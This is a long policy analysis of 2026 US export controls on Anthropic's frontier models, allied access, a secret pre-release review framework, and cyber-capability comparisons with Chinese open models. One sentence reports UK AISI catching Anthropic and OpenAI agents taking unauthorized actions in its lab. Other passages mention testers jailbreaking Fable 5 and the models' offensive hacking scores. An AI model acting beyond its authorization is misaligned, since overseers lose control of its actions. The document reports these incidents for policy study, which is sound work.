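The University of Surrey published a paper recommending that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Contracts offer little protection because Anthropic's terms let the company suspend service immediately if the law requires it. A government could also break its guarantee, but it would then be accountable to an ally.

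One US official told the New York Post that exempting any other country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical" (reproduced in Awesome Capital, *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models*, 2026). That objection makes some sense if officials feared spies with false identities, but it is weaker against a list of vetted organizations. Ten days later, Commerce accepted such a list for American organizations.

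The scheme became much less urgent on June 30, when Commerce lifted the controls. It would still have been useful for Mythos 5, because Anthropic continued to coordinate foreign access to that model with the US government. Chatham House warned that a scheme limited to certain countries would increase fears of a cybersecurity gap between those with access and those without.

### The meetings after Evian

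Ministers discussed frontier AI again in September, but they focused mostly on safety. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, convened a meeting of like-minded ministers on September 18. Four days later he said he had talked with G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before their release (The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026)). Prime Minister Mark Carney had suggested modeling it on the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system.

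On October 20 the G7's digital and technology ministers met online to follow up on the summit. The United States took part. As chair, France issued a statement calling for a coordinated approach to understanding the risks of frontier models and sharing information about incidents, according to the Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026).

The ministers considered a high-level group to coordinate the G7's work on frontier AI, including in an emergency, but did not decide to create it. The G7 now divides this work among four groups, which deal with digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs. In a case like the June order, officials in all four might work on the same problem separately. The Japanese report mentions no plan for sharing models.

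A smaller group of governments went further on November 9, when Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration committing to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The signatories also agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to set up a public repository for them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed as well, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

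The signatories want advanced AI to be "widely available to all", but this shared aim gives no country a right to a particular model. The United States, which had cut off access in June, did not sign that day, nor did Britain, Germany, Italy or Japan. The declaration remained open to other countries.

### The United Kingdom

Britain had a stronger claim to special treatment than most allies because UK AISI had tested Anthropic's models for the company. In *Europe 2031*, a scenario described by the New Statesman (2026), the United States gives its allies different levels of access to AI. Britain is in the top group because it belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, while most European countries are in the second group.

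In June there was no top group of allies. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House to exempt British nationals and companies. A source told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. US officials indicated that if they relaxed the controls, they would more likely do so for the whole world than for Britain alone (City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*), and they later relaxed the controls on Fable 5 for the whole world.

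The order probably interrupted AISI's testing too, though neither the British government nor Anthropic appears to have confirmed it. The June 12 letter exempted no foreign government, so Anthropic would have needed a license to keep giving AISI access to Fable 5. Chatham House also counted foreign safety institutes among those affected by US limits on access. AISI could still study its existing results, but it could hardly check whether Anthropic had fixed the weaknesses AISI had found.

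AISI was testing Anthropic's systems again by August, when it caught agents from Anthropic and OpenAI taking unauthorized actions in its lab. The exact date it regained access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 is not public.

**A second interruption in September.** On September 1 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organizations without first giving it to AISI. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic gave no reason and said only that it was working with the US government to expand access to more partners at home and abroad.

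The British government avoided criticizing Anthropic. The Cabinet Office said that AISI continued to work closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week. At that point, Anthropic's decision could still have been an exception.

By September 25 it looked more like American policy. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted US officials to review new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before AISI tested them. By then, Anthropic had declined to submit a second model within a month, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

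The administration reversed itself about two weeks later. The White House again allows American developers to show AISI their models before release, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes the reversal to private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

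Butcher describes the earlier policy as an order and says it prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. The Straits Times calls it a request, which is more likely because no license requirement or other legal order appears to be public. This explanation for the restriction is plausible but uncertain, because the policy became public more than three weeks after Anthropic released the model.

Critics disagreed about the lesson. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organization, wrote that any British strategy relying on AISI for more than two years "is unserious". He argued that the United States increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thought excluding AISI set a bad precedent for safety because it had more overall capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI.

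Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wanted governments to require independent testing. Britain could require tests before a developer sells a model there, but this would not help if the developer kept the model in the United States. The EU faces the same limit under the AI Act.

The access Britain regained in October also differed from what it had asked for in June. AISI can test a model for dangerous abilities, but a British bank cannot use AISI's access to look for flaws in its own software. The government plans to use frontier AI to protect its own departments from cyberattacks and to tighten the rules on how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches.

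### Canada and Japan

Before the order, Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, called Mythos "serious enough to warrant the attention of all the finance ministers", Jones reported.

After the order, Canada mainly sought partners for testing. On October 13, two days after the report that AISI could again receive unreleased models, Canada and the United Kingdom renewed their partnership from 2024. They agreed to share more information about frontier models, including sensitive material through Five Eyes channels, and to explore staff exchanges and joint evaluations (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026)).

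Through the partnership, Canada could learn about models that it cannot test itself. But if the United States again stopped AISI from seeing new models, Canada would lose that information too. In June, the two countries had also joined a Five Eyes call for organizations to act on AI-related cyber risks. It is unclear whether the call was connected to the US order.

Japan's documented response was to promote the Hiroshima AI Process, which it launched in 2023 while chairing the G7. Under this process, developers voluntarily report how they follow an international code of conduct. At the October meeting, Japan's communications minister, Hisayuki Fujii, said the process had to respond quickly to new risks. He also offered to cooperate on risk assessment and information sharing.

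By October 2026, 31 organizations had submitted reports under the latest version, up from 19 in the first round in April 2025. Each round included seven Japanese organizations. The reports can help Japanese officials compare developers' safety practices, but a developer can submit one and still withhold its best model from Japan.

### Comparing the responses

The table covers countries whose governments responded publicly. ENISA's separate negotiations with Anthropic concerned the EU as a whole. The table leaves out private members of Project Glasswing because Anthropic has not published a full list by country.

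| Country | Access before June 12 | What it lost | What it sought | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Public use of Fable 5; testing by AISI | Fable 5 until July 1; probably AISI's access for a time | In June, an exemption for its people and companies; in the fall, a return to testing before release | No exemption; the White House again allows testing before release |
| France | Public use of Fable 5 | Fable 5 until July 1 | Access through trusted partners | No known scheme; signed the November declaration |
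| Germany | Public use of Fable 5 | Fable 5 until July 1 | Close coordination with the US government | No known agreement on access |
| Canada | Public use of Fable 5 | Fable 5 until July 1 | An international board to evaluate models | The board is still a proposal; Canada works with AISI |
| Japan | Public use of Fable 5 | Fable 5 until July 1 | G7 cooperation on risks and information | The G7 has not decided on a high-level group |

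The public in all five countries regained access to Fable 5 on the same day, so Britain's testing relationship did not restore its access any sooner. American organizations regained access to Mythos 5 first because they were American, whether or not they had tested it for Anthropic.

The relationship may have made Anthropic's position harder. SiliconANGLE initially linked the US order to AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5, although later reports traced the order to Amazon's research. Still, a tester that finds serious weaknesses in a model can give officials a reason to restrict it, even if the tester wants to keep testing it.

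The relationship probably helped in October. Britain could ask the White House to restore a specific arrangement that had worked for years, and the administration agreed within weeks. France's request at Evian was much broader, since it would have required new rules on who could use the models and for what. The October decision restored AISI's access but did not make it a right. Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power*, had pointed out in September that this access depended on the goodwill of American companies and perhaps of the US government.

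## From one order to government review of new models

Ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of new frontier models. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but after June 12 developers knew the government had another way to stop a release. On June 26, OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-5.6, at officials' request. Critics on the left and right call the arrangement licensing in practice, and the government has refused to publish its rules.

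### The executive order of June 2

Some officials had wanted more. According to Just Security, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested in the spring that new models be vetted before release "just like an FDA drug". In May Trump pulled an earlier draft hours before the signing ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American companies in the race with China.

He signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design the following process:

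1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's cyber abilities.
2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.
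4. The developer releases the model more widely. The order sets no timetable for this step.

The order's 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, although many summaries, including one by the law firm King & Spalding, describe them as a period before public release. If a developer gave the government a model on March 1, trusted partners might get it on March 31 and everyone else, presumably including most foreign customers, some weeks later.

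The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. A developer that disagrees with the director's decision cannot ask anyone else to review it.

The order's disclaimer that "nothing in this section" authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models covers only the section on frontier models. Another clause preserves every power agencies already have by law, and a third says nobody can enforce the order in court. So Commerce could use export control law against Anthropic ten days later without formally breaching the order, and Anthropic could not have relied on the disclaimer in a lawsuit.

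Trump also ordered the Treasury, together with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days. The clearinghouse, which officials named GOLD EAGLE, is supposed to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them, and decide which patches come first. That could help maintainers who get several reports of the same flaw. Foreign users of the software would benefit too, although the order gives allied governments no part in the work.

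Participation is voluntary, and companies may hesitate to share details of unpatched flaws without legal protection. Protect Democracy (2026), a nonprofit suing for records about GOLD EAGLE, told a court that the program depended on statutory protections due to expire on September 30 unless Congress renewed them.

### Which models the framework covers

Officials finished the framework on July 31 and showed it to selected companies the following week. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the White House meeting agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish it, so information about its contents comes mainly from people who spoke to reporters.

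According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. They also seem broader than the order's test, which concerns only cyber abilities. If the report is right, the framework might cover a model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at biology.

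During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment. The framework limits which employees can use it and requires detailed logs of who does. Several officials from different parts of the administration take part, and they encouraged companies to submit near-final versions. Testing a near-final version makes the results more relevant but leaves the developer less time to fix a problem.

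The framework excludes open models and does not restrict them after release, so it does not apply to Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The administration was already considering whether to extend the framework to open models, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026).

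### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government tried this kind of control five weeks before the framework existed. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch.

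OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government would approve access to GPT-5.6 "on a customer by customer basis", according to a memo reported by The Decoder. OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on June 26 it released the model to about 20 government-approved companies and said it expected to add more the following week (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026).

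On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The two developers' experiences compare as follows:

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Sent a binding letter three days after release | Made a request before release |
| Who acted | The Commerce Department | Two White House offices |
| Who could use the model in the meantime | No customers | About 20 approved companies at first |
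| Time until the government allowed general access | 18 days | 12 days |
| Stated penalty for refusing | Civil and criminal | None |

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its own case voluntary but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders, "global partners" and others (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*).

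Foreign customers seem to have been excluded from the first group. On the day of the release, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the recipients as a small set of US companies. If so, a French bank had to wait until the broad launch, as did most American banks. No export control applied, so OpenAI could legally have served the French bank on June 26, but it did not because officials had not approved the bank.

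### What happened to later models

A list the government filed in Protect Democracy's lawsuit is the best evidence that the practice continued. It describes 28 messages to AI developers between June 25 and September 17, each naming trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The messages began the day before OpenAI's limited release. September 17 may only be when officials stopped searching for records, since the two sides had agreed on the scope of the search two days earlier.

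The government says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to ONCD. Developers apparently propose customers for approval, and officials reply with the ones they have cleared. Of the 28 records, 27 are emails and one is a letter from Commerce, possibly the June 26 letter that let listed American organizations use Mythos 5.

The list names neither the companies nor the models, so it does not show whether Google took part or which later releases went through the review. Protect Democracy alleged in its September complaint that new models were "moving through the secret review process now", but did not name any either (Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026)).

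In the two best-known releases of that month, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organizations, while OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to UK AISI before its release and to ENISA soon after. The difference in foreign access may come from the companies' own policies as much as from the government's, because Anthropic had restricted every earlier Mythos model too.

When the framework was completed, allied governments did not know how it would apply to them. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The EU declined to comment and the United Kingdom did not respond. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House had asked in September for American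 officials to see new models before UK AISI did, which suggests that, for a few weeks, it wanted to delay such sharing.

### Whether this is licensing in practice

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case for calling the arrangement a license. He argues that the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He thinks these steps together amount to licensing, even though none does alone. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing the government take Anthropic's models away, and Conner thinks every future frontier model will face the same threat.

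Conner works for a progressive organization that often opposes Trump, but he accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. His main worry is that officials could abuse their power, for example by secretly approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or by favoring a company in which the president's family had invested.

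The Foundation for American Innovation, which has no such partisan motive, reached the same conclusion earlier. When Trump signed the order, a writer for the foundation argued that it would lead to "de facto involuntary licensing", and said in a June 26 post that the cases of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 proved this.

In a social media post quoted by King & Spalding, the White House said it was not conducting AI model oversight, because "that level of government overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation". The America First Policy Institute, which is sympathetic to the administration, sees the order as a way to standardize what developers already did. OpenAI, for example, had its own program that gave vetted security staff access to some models before the public.

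That is a fair account of the order as written, but it does not explain why officials should approve individual customers or decide when OpenAI could sell to the public.

A developer can skip the review and release its model without breaking any law, but BIS can then send it a letter like the one that shut down Fable 5. Doubts about the letter's legality give the developer little protection, because a court case takes much longer than a product launch. An unnamed source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

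A developer that cooperates with the government can still face export controls. Anthropic had let Commerce test Fable 5 and, by its account, had told officials the release date. The executive order gives developers that complete the review no protection from export controls.

Conner's claim is legally wrong, since nothing made it illegal to release GPT-5.6 without approval, but it is mostly right about how a large developer has to behave. The arrangement also lacks the features that make ordinary licensing tolerable for companies, such as published criteria and a written refusal they can challenge. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* criticizes the executive order as part of a familiar pattern in which the administration relies on broad discretion and bypasses ordinary rules.

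### The refusal to release the framework

Protect Democracy requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public demand federal records, and sued on September 1. The group also wanted the names of the companies involved and the program's legal basis, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). That month more than two dozen organizations from the left and right urged the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor.

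The government had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September over the lawsuit, but then declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November. The letter is dated October 30. It covers 30 records with a total of 60 pages, and the government withheld every page:

- the framework itself, seven pages long
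- a seven-page draft of the executive order from May 24
- the 28 messages about trusted partners, 46 pages in all.

The government said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the messages contained confidential business information. It also cited the privacy of the president's communications and of legal advice.

Protect Democracy had asked what legal authority the framework rested on, and the government answered with the second record, a draft of the order that created the framework. The draft reportedly includes a discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, so lawyers did consider the question. But if they wrote a separate analysis after June 12, when export controls became involved, these agencies did not list it.

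There is a good case for keeping the hacking test secret, because publishing it would help developers train models to pass it and might show attackers what to look for. Neither reason explains why companies cannot read the rules on deadlines and appeals. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which generally opposes heavy regulation, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

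### Three designs for a standing process

Congress or the administration could replace the present arrangement with a law, a public rule under the EAR or truly voluntary testing. The table compares these options.

| | Statute with published criteria | Export rule with a license exception for allies | Voluntary testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | A model meets the criteria | A developer wants to provide a listed model to foreigners | A developer submits a model |
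| Who decides? | The agency Congress chooses | BIS, usually with other departments | The developer |
| How does a company appeal? | In court | Mainly within the Commerce Department | It does not need to, because it can release the model anyway |
| What is an ally told? | Whatever the statute requires | The published conditions for its exception | Whatever the developer or the US government shares |

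Conner wants Congress to pass a law giving the executive branch a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. The government would have to disclose that it had used the power, courts could review the decision, and Congress might be able to override it. He wants these safeguards to apply whichever law officials use, including export control law. Congress already has several bills to work from. One of them, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, according to Tech Policy Press.

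The government could publish its criteria for which models it reviews and still keep the test classified. Tech Policy Press suggests a public threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the government will review their model. Models above the threshold would then go through secret tests. A threshold based on computing power would need frequent updates.

Anthropic, which lost the most from the June order, supports part of this idea. It has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, which agreed but called the existing system arbitrary. The usual objection is delay. A six-month review would use up much of a model's commercial life, and Chinese competitors would not have to wait. A statute could address this by setting a deadline after which the developer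 may release the model unless the government has given written reasons to stop it.

**An export rule** would suit allies best, because they would know in advance what they could have. It could include a license exception, which is a standing permission to export without applying each time. BIS took a similar approach in the AI Diffusion Rule, which listed 18 allies.

The same example shows the weakness of the design. Poland was not on the list, and a new list would also disappoint some country. BIS would have to establish that using a hosted model is an export, which is doubtful under current law, or wait for Congress to pass a law saying so. An export rule also would not stop a criminal in Ohio from using the model, so it would leave most of the problem in place if the model is too dangerous for any anonymous user.

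The exception would work better if it depended on where a customer is based. A German hospital could then let its Indian and Turkish staff use the model without checking their passports. BIS could still require the developer to verify the hospital's identity, which would partly address the concern about spies who open accounts under false names.

**Voluntary testing** is the quickest design to set up, and government testers already know how to do it. It gives officials an early look at a model without making them responsible for every release, but a developer that expects bad results could decline to take part. According to Just Security, the government's benchmark could be a sound basis for a review, but the administration undermined it by refusing to make the review binding.

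The testing would be voluntary only if developers also believed that BIS would not punish them for refusing. The government could promise to use export controls only when it has evidence about a particular model, and to put that evidence in writing. It is unlikely to give up the power altogether, because officials would want it if a model turned out to be much more dangerous than the tests had shown.

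These designs can work together. Congress could decide when the government may stop a release at home, BIS could publish the terms that apply to foreigners, and developers could submit models for testing before either question arose. Conner's safeguards would inform companies, courts and Congress, but not allies. Unless the law also required someone to notify allied users first, Spain's health ministry, for example, would learn of a suspension from the news.

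## Whether keeping models from allies improves security

Any of these designs could let the United States keep its best models from allies, but officials have not published a full argument that doing so makes the country safer. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) opposes the controls but accepts that it is reasonable to worry that a hostile group could use a model like Mythos against fragile financial systems and infrastructure if the model's safeguards failed.

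That danger justifies keeping the model from allies only if four things are true:

1. The model lets attackers do something they could not already do.
2. Giving allies access makes it more likely that adversaries get access too.
3. Adversaries who are shut out need a long time to get a similar model.
4. The delay prevents more harm than allied defenders could have prevented with the model.

Lawmakers and regulators were still weighing new limits on foreign access after Commerce lifted the June controls, according to the National Committee on United States-China Relations.

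### What attackers gain

Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was in writing exploits. Epoch AI explains that people underrated this at first because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored near the maximum on many of the tests comparing them. Harder tests later revealed a large gap.

Weaker models already help with much of the easier work in a cyberattack. Lawfare cites an evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, which found that it "performs competitively on structured cyber security tasks" against American models released about two months earlier. It was worse at finding and exploiting flaws, so an attacker without Mythos lacks help mainly with these hardest steps.

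The case for withholding Fable 5 from allies is weaker because its classifiers block most exploit work. Fable 5 would be as dangerous as Mythos 5 only if someone had a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic knew of none at the end of June.

### Whether allied access leaks to adversaries

A spy can use a hosted model without an ally's help. R Street, a think tank that favors free markets, notes that users need little more than an email address to sign up and can disguise their location with a virtual private network. The June order also did not stop an American from passing the model's answers to a foreigner. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the Chinese group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used ordinary commercial accounts.

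Keeping models from allies removes only part of the security risk, because someone who can pose as a French customer can probably pose as an American one too. If a developer's identity checks are good enough to catch a fake American customer, it can use similar checks on French customers. Allied access does add some risk, because it creates more accounts to steal and because US officials can investigate a suspicious company more easily in the United States than in an allied country.

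Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, can also leak a model's capabilities, but more slowly. The Decoder reported that the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling Fable for its Kimi K3 model. Fable 5 was available for three days in June and about two weeks in July before Moonshot released Kimi K3. That might be long enough to improve a nearly finished model, but hardly long enough to build one from scratch.

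The Decoder also suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was weak at hacking. This is plausible, because a developer cannot copy exploits that Fable 5's classifiers block. If this explanation is right, the safeguards on a model's answers also limit what others can copy by distilling it.

If distillation has helped Chinese developers catch up, that is a serious argument for restricting wide access. But they can distill models through American accounts as well as allied ones, so limiting bulk use would address the problem more directly than excluding allies.

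### How long adversaries have to wait

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 a week after its release and found it well behind the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model most capable at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | 76% |
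| Full code execution, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps completed in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and measures how far the model gets toward a working exploit. An early milestone is crashing the program, and the most serious is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target. Models get credit for partial progress, so Kimi K3 could score 32% without completing any exploits.

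Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is quite uncertain because the way Moonshot hosted the model allowed only a few tests, and the rating rests on ExploitBench alone. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so the gap shows what an attacker would gain from an unrestricted model such as Mythos 5, not from the public version of Fable 5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so some criminals might get more help from it than from Fable 5.

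Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. The simulated network had no active defenders, but the testers still concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access to their networks.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI compared each open model with an older closed model that had similar results. The latest estimate is based on GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, which matched a closed model from February on short tasks and one from November 2025 in simulated networks. AISI was less confident in the network comparison because it had only a few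 networks to test on.

The institute warned that open models might not repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring, but Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did. Moonshot released the model in October 2026 and published its weights in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models performed about equally on three new simulated networks with stronger security measures.

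On a small company network, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, a difference too small to mean much. Only Kimi completed a harder version, and it did so once. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, adds that each successful attack cost about $42. Kimi refused none of the tasks. Neither model completed the hardest network, though OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both had.

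About five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, anyone could download a model with roughly the same hacking ability. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027.

Restrictions on access explain only part of this lag, because a Chinese developer needs time to build a competitive model whether or not a bank in Paris can use Mythos 5. At most, excluding allies prevents some adversaries from using an allied account until they have their own model, and makes distillation somewhat harder.

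Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that withholding technology may speed up rivals' progress. They point out that China narrowed the gap with the United States during three years of chip controls, and suggest that the controls pushed it to build cheaper models. But China might have caught up faster without the controls, so the narrowing gap alone does not show that they backfired.

### What the United States loses when allies patch late

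UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and fix flaws before attackers can download something similar. Allied defenders without access to those models lose that time.

The resulting damage can reach the United States through shared software. Suppose a company in Munich writes the program that controls water pumps in Bavaria and Ohio. With Mythos 5, the company might find a serious flaw and send both utilities a fix. Without the model, it may not find the flaw until an attacker has used it, and the Ohio utility cannot fix the program on its own because it did not write it.

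Attackers can also reach a company through its suppliers. If a Danish firm services machines at an American drug factory over the internet, an attacker who breaks into the firm may be able to use that connection to get into the factory, even if the factory has patched all its own computers.

The United States also loses information when it excludes allied governments. Chatham House argues that restricting foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence and trust that governments would need in a global crisis caused by AI, such as a financial crash. British testers jailbroke Fable 5 within hours in June, and they produced the Kimi K3 assessment with CAISI.

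A ban on foreigners using the models also affects defenders inside American companies. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that up to 70% of technical staff at leading US labs were born abroad, and conclude that a ban keeps most of the labs' engineers from using their own best models. This overstates the effect, since many of those engineers are presumably citizens or permanent residents, whom the June order did not cover.

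The harm to allies' defenses is also limited. Anthropic can scan open-source software itself and report flaws to maintainers in any country, and those maintainers already have more reports than they can handle. Woodward and Rogoyski note that defenders can sort alerts, review code and prioritize patches without a frontier model. The harm is probably greatest for software whose code only a foreign company can see.

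### When a delay is worth its cost

An invented example can show how these effects compare. Only the five-month delay has some basis in evidence, because it falls within UK AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months. The other assumptions are:

- An adversary with the model would cause $100 million of damage a month in the United States.
- Allied defenders with the model would fix 200 flaws in software that Americans also use. Without it, they would fix each one five months later.
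- Each unfixed flaw costs Americans an average of $100,000 a month.

Slower patching then costs 200 × 5 × $100,000, or $100 million. The benefit of excluding allies depends on the chance that an adversary would get in through an allied account and could not get in any other way.

| | Anyone in an allied country may sign up | Only vetted allied defenders get access |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed chance that an adversary gets in this way | 40% | 5% |
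| Damage prevented by excluding allies | 40% × 5 × $100 million = $200 million | 5% × 5 × $100 million = $25 million |
| Cost of slower patching | $100 million | $100 million |
| Net result of excluding allies | $100 million gained | $75 million lost |

With these numbers, the benefit of excluding allies outweighs the harm only if the chance is above 20%. A longer delay would not change that threshold, because it would increase the benefit and the harm in the same proportion. This assumption is realistic if the delay ends when someone publishes an open-weight model, since allies can download it on the same day as adversaries.

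The result changes if the adversary gains access another way sooner, for example by stealing an American account after one month. Excluding all allied users then prevents only $40 million of damage, while the patches still come five months late, so the policy causes a net loss of $60 million.

The example leaves out damage in allied countries. It also treats the cost of an unfixed flaw as constant, although a flaw is less dangerous if no attacker has a model that can find it. If keeping such models from allies also kept them from attackers, slow patching would cost less than $100 million. But the example suggests that giving vetted allied defenders access can be better than excluding them, even for a government that counts only American losses.

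### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has restricted software exports before. In the 1990s it controlled strong encryption as a munition, arguing that adversaries would use it to protect their communications. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the controls failed. Researchers published the methods, programmers shared free software, and companies pressed the government to let them sell their products. By 2000 the government had largely dismantled the restrictions. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that BIS has controlled encryption tools for decades and still has rules for them.

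A hosted model is much easier to withhold than an encryption program was, because foreign customers never have a copy of the model. Once someone abroad had an encryption program, they could keep using it and give copies to others.

A frontier model is also harder for rivals to recreate than encryption software. A good programmer abroad could write a program from a published encryption method, but building a model like Mythos takes thousands of chips and a large expert staff as well as published research. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore think controls on models may eventually fail but will "fail slowly", and that a country without access can suffer real harm in the meantime.

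The comparison with encryption fits open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro better. The United States can still withhold Mythos 5 itself, but since November it has been unable to withhold that level of hacking ability.

Encryption, like Mythos, also has a defensive use. Foreign banks wanted strong encryption to protect their customers, and they might now want Mythos 5 to find flaws in their software. In both cases, a rule meant for adversaries also denied this protection to friendly buyers.

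### Whether customers leave American suppliers

Macron argued at Evian that nobody would buy AI that someone could switch off at any moment. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said more mildly that it is "never a good idea to have one option". Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, which quotes Carney, also reports that the research firm Gartner expected more government shutdowns of models already in use. R Street says any future administration could use the same power against another company.

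If customers move to models on their own servers, American developers lose sales and can no longer watch for misuse, and the US government can no longer cut off access. Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers were using its hosted service. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman found that countries at the center of global networks can monitor other users and cut them off. Drawing on that research, Woodward and Rogoyski write that repeated use of this power drives users away faster.

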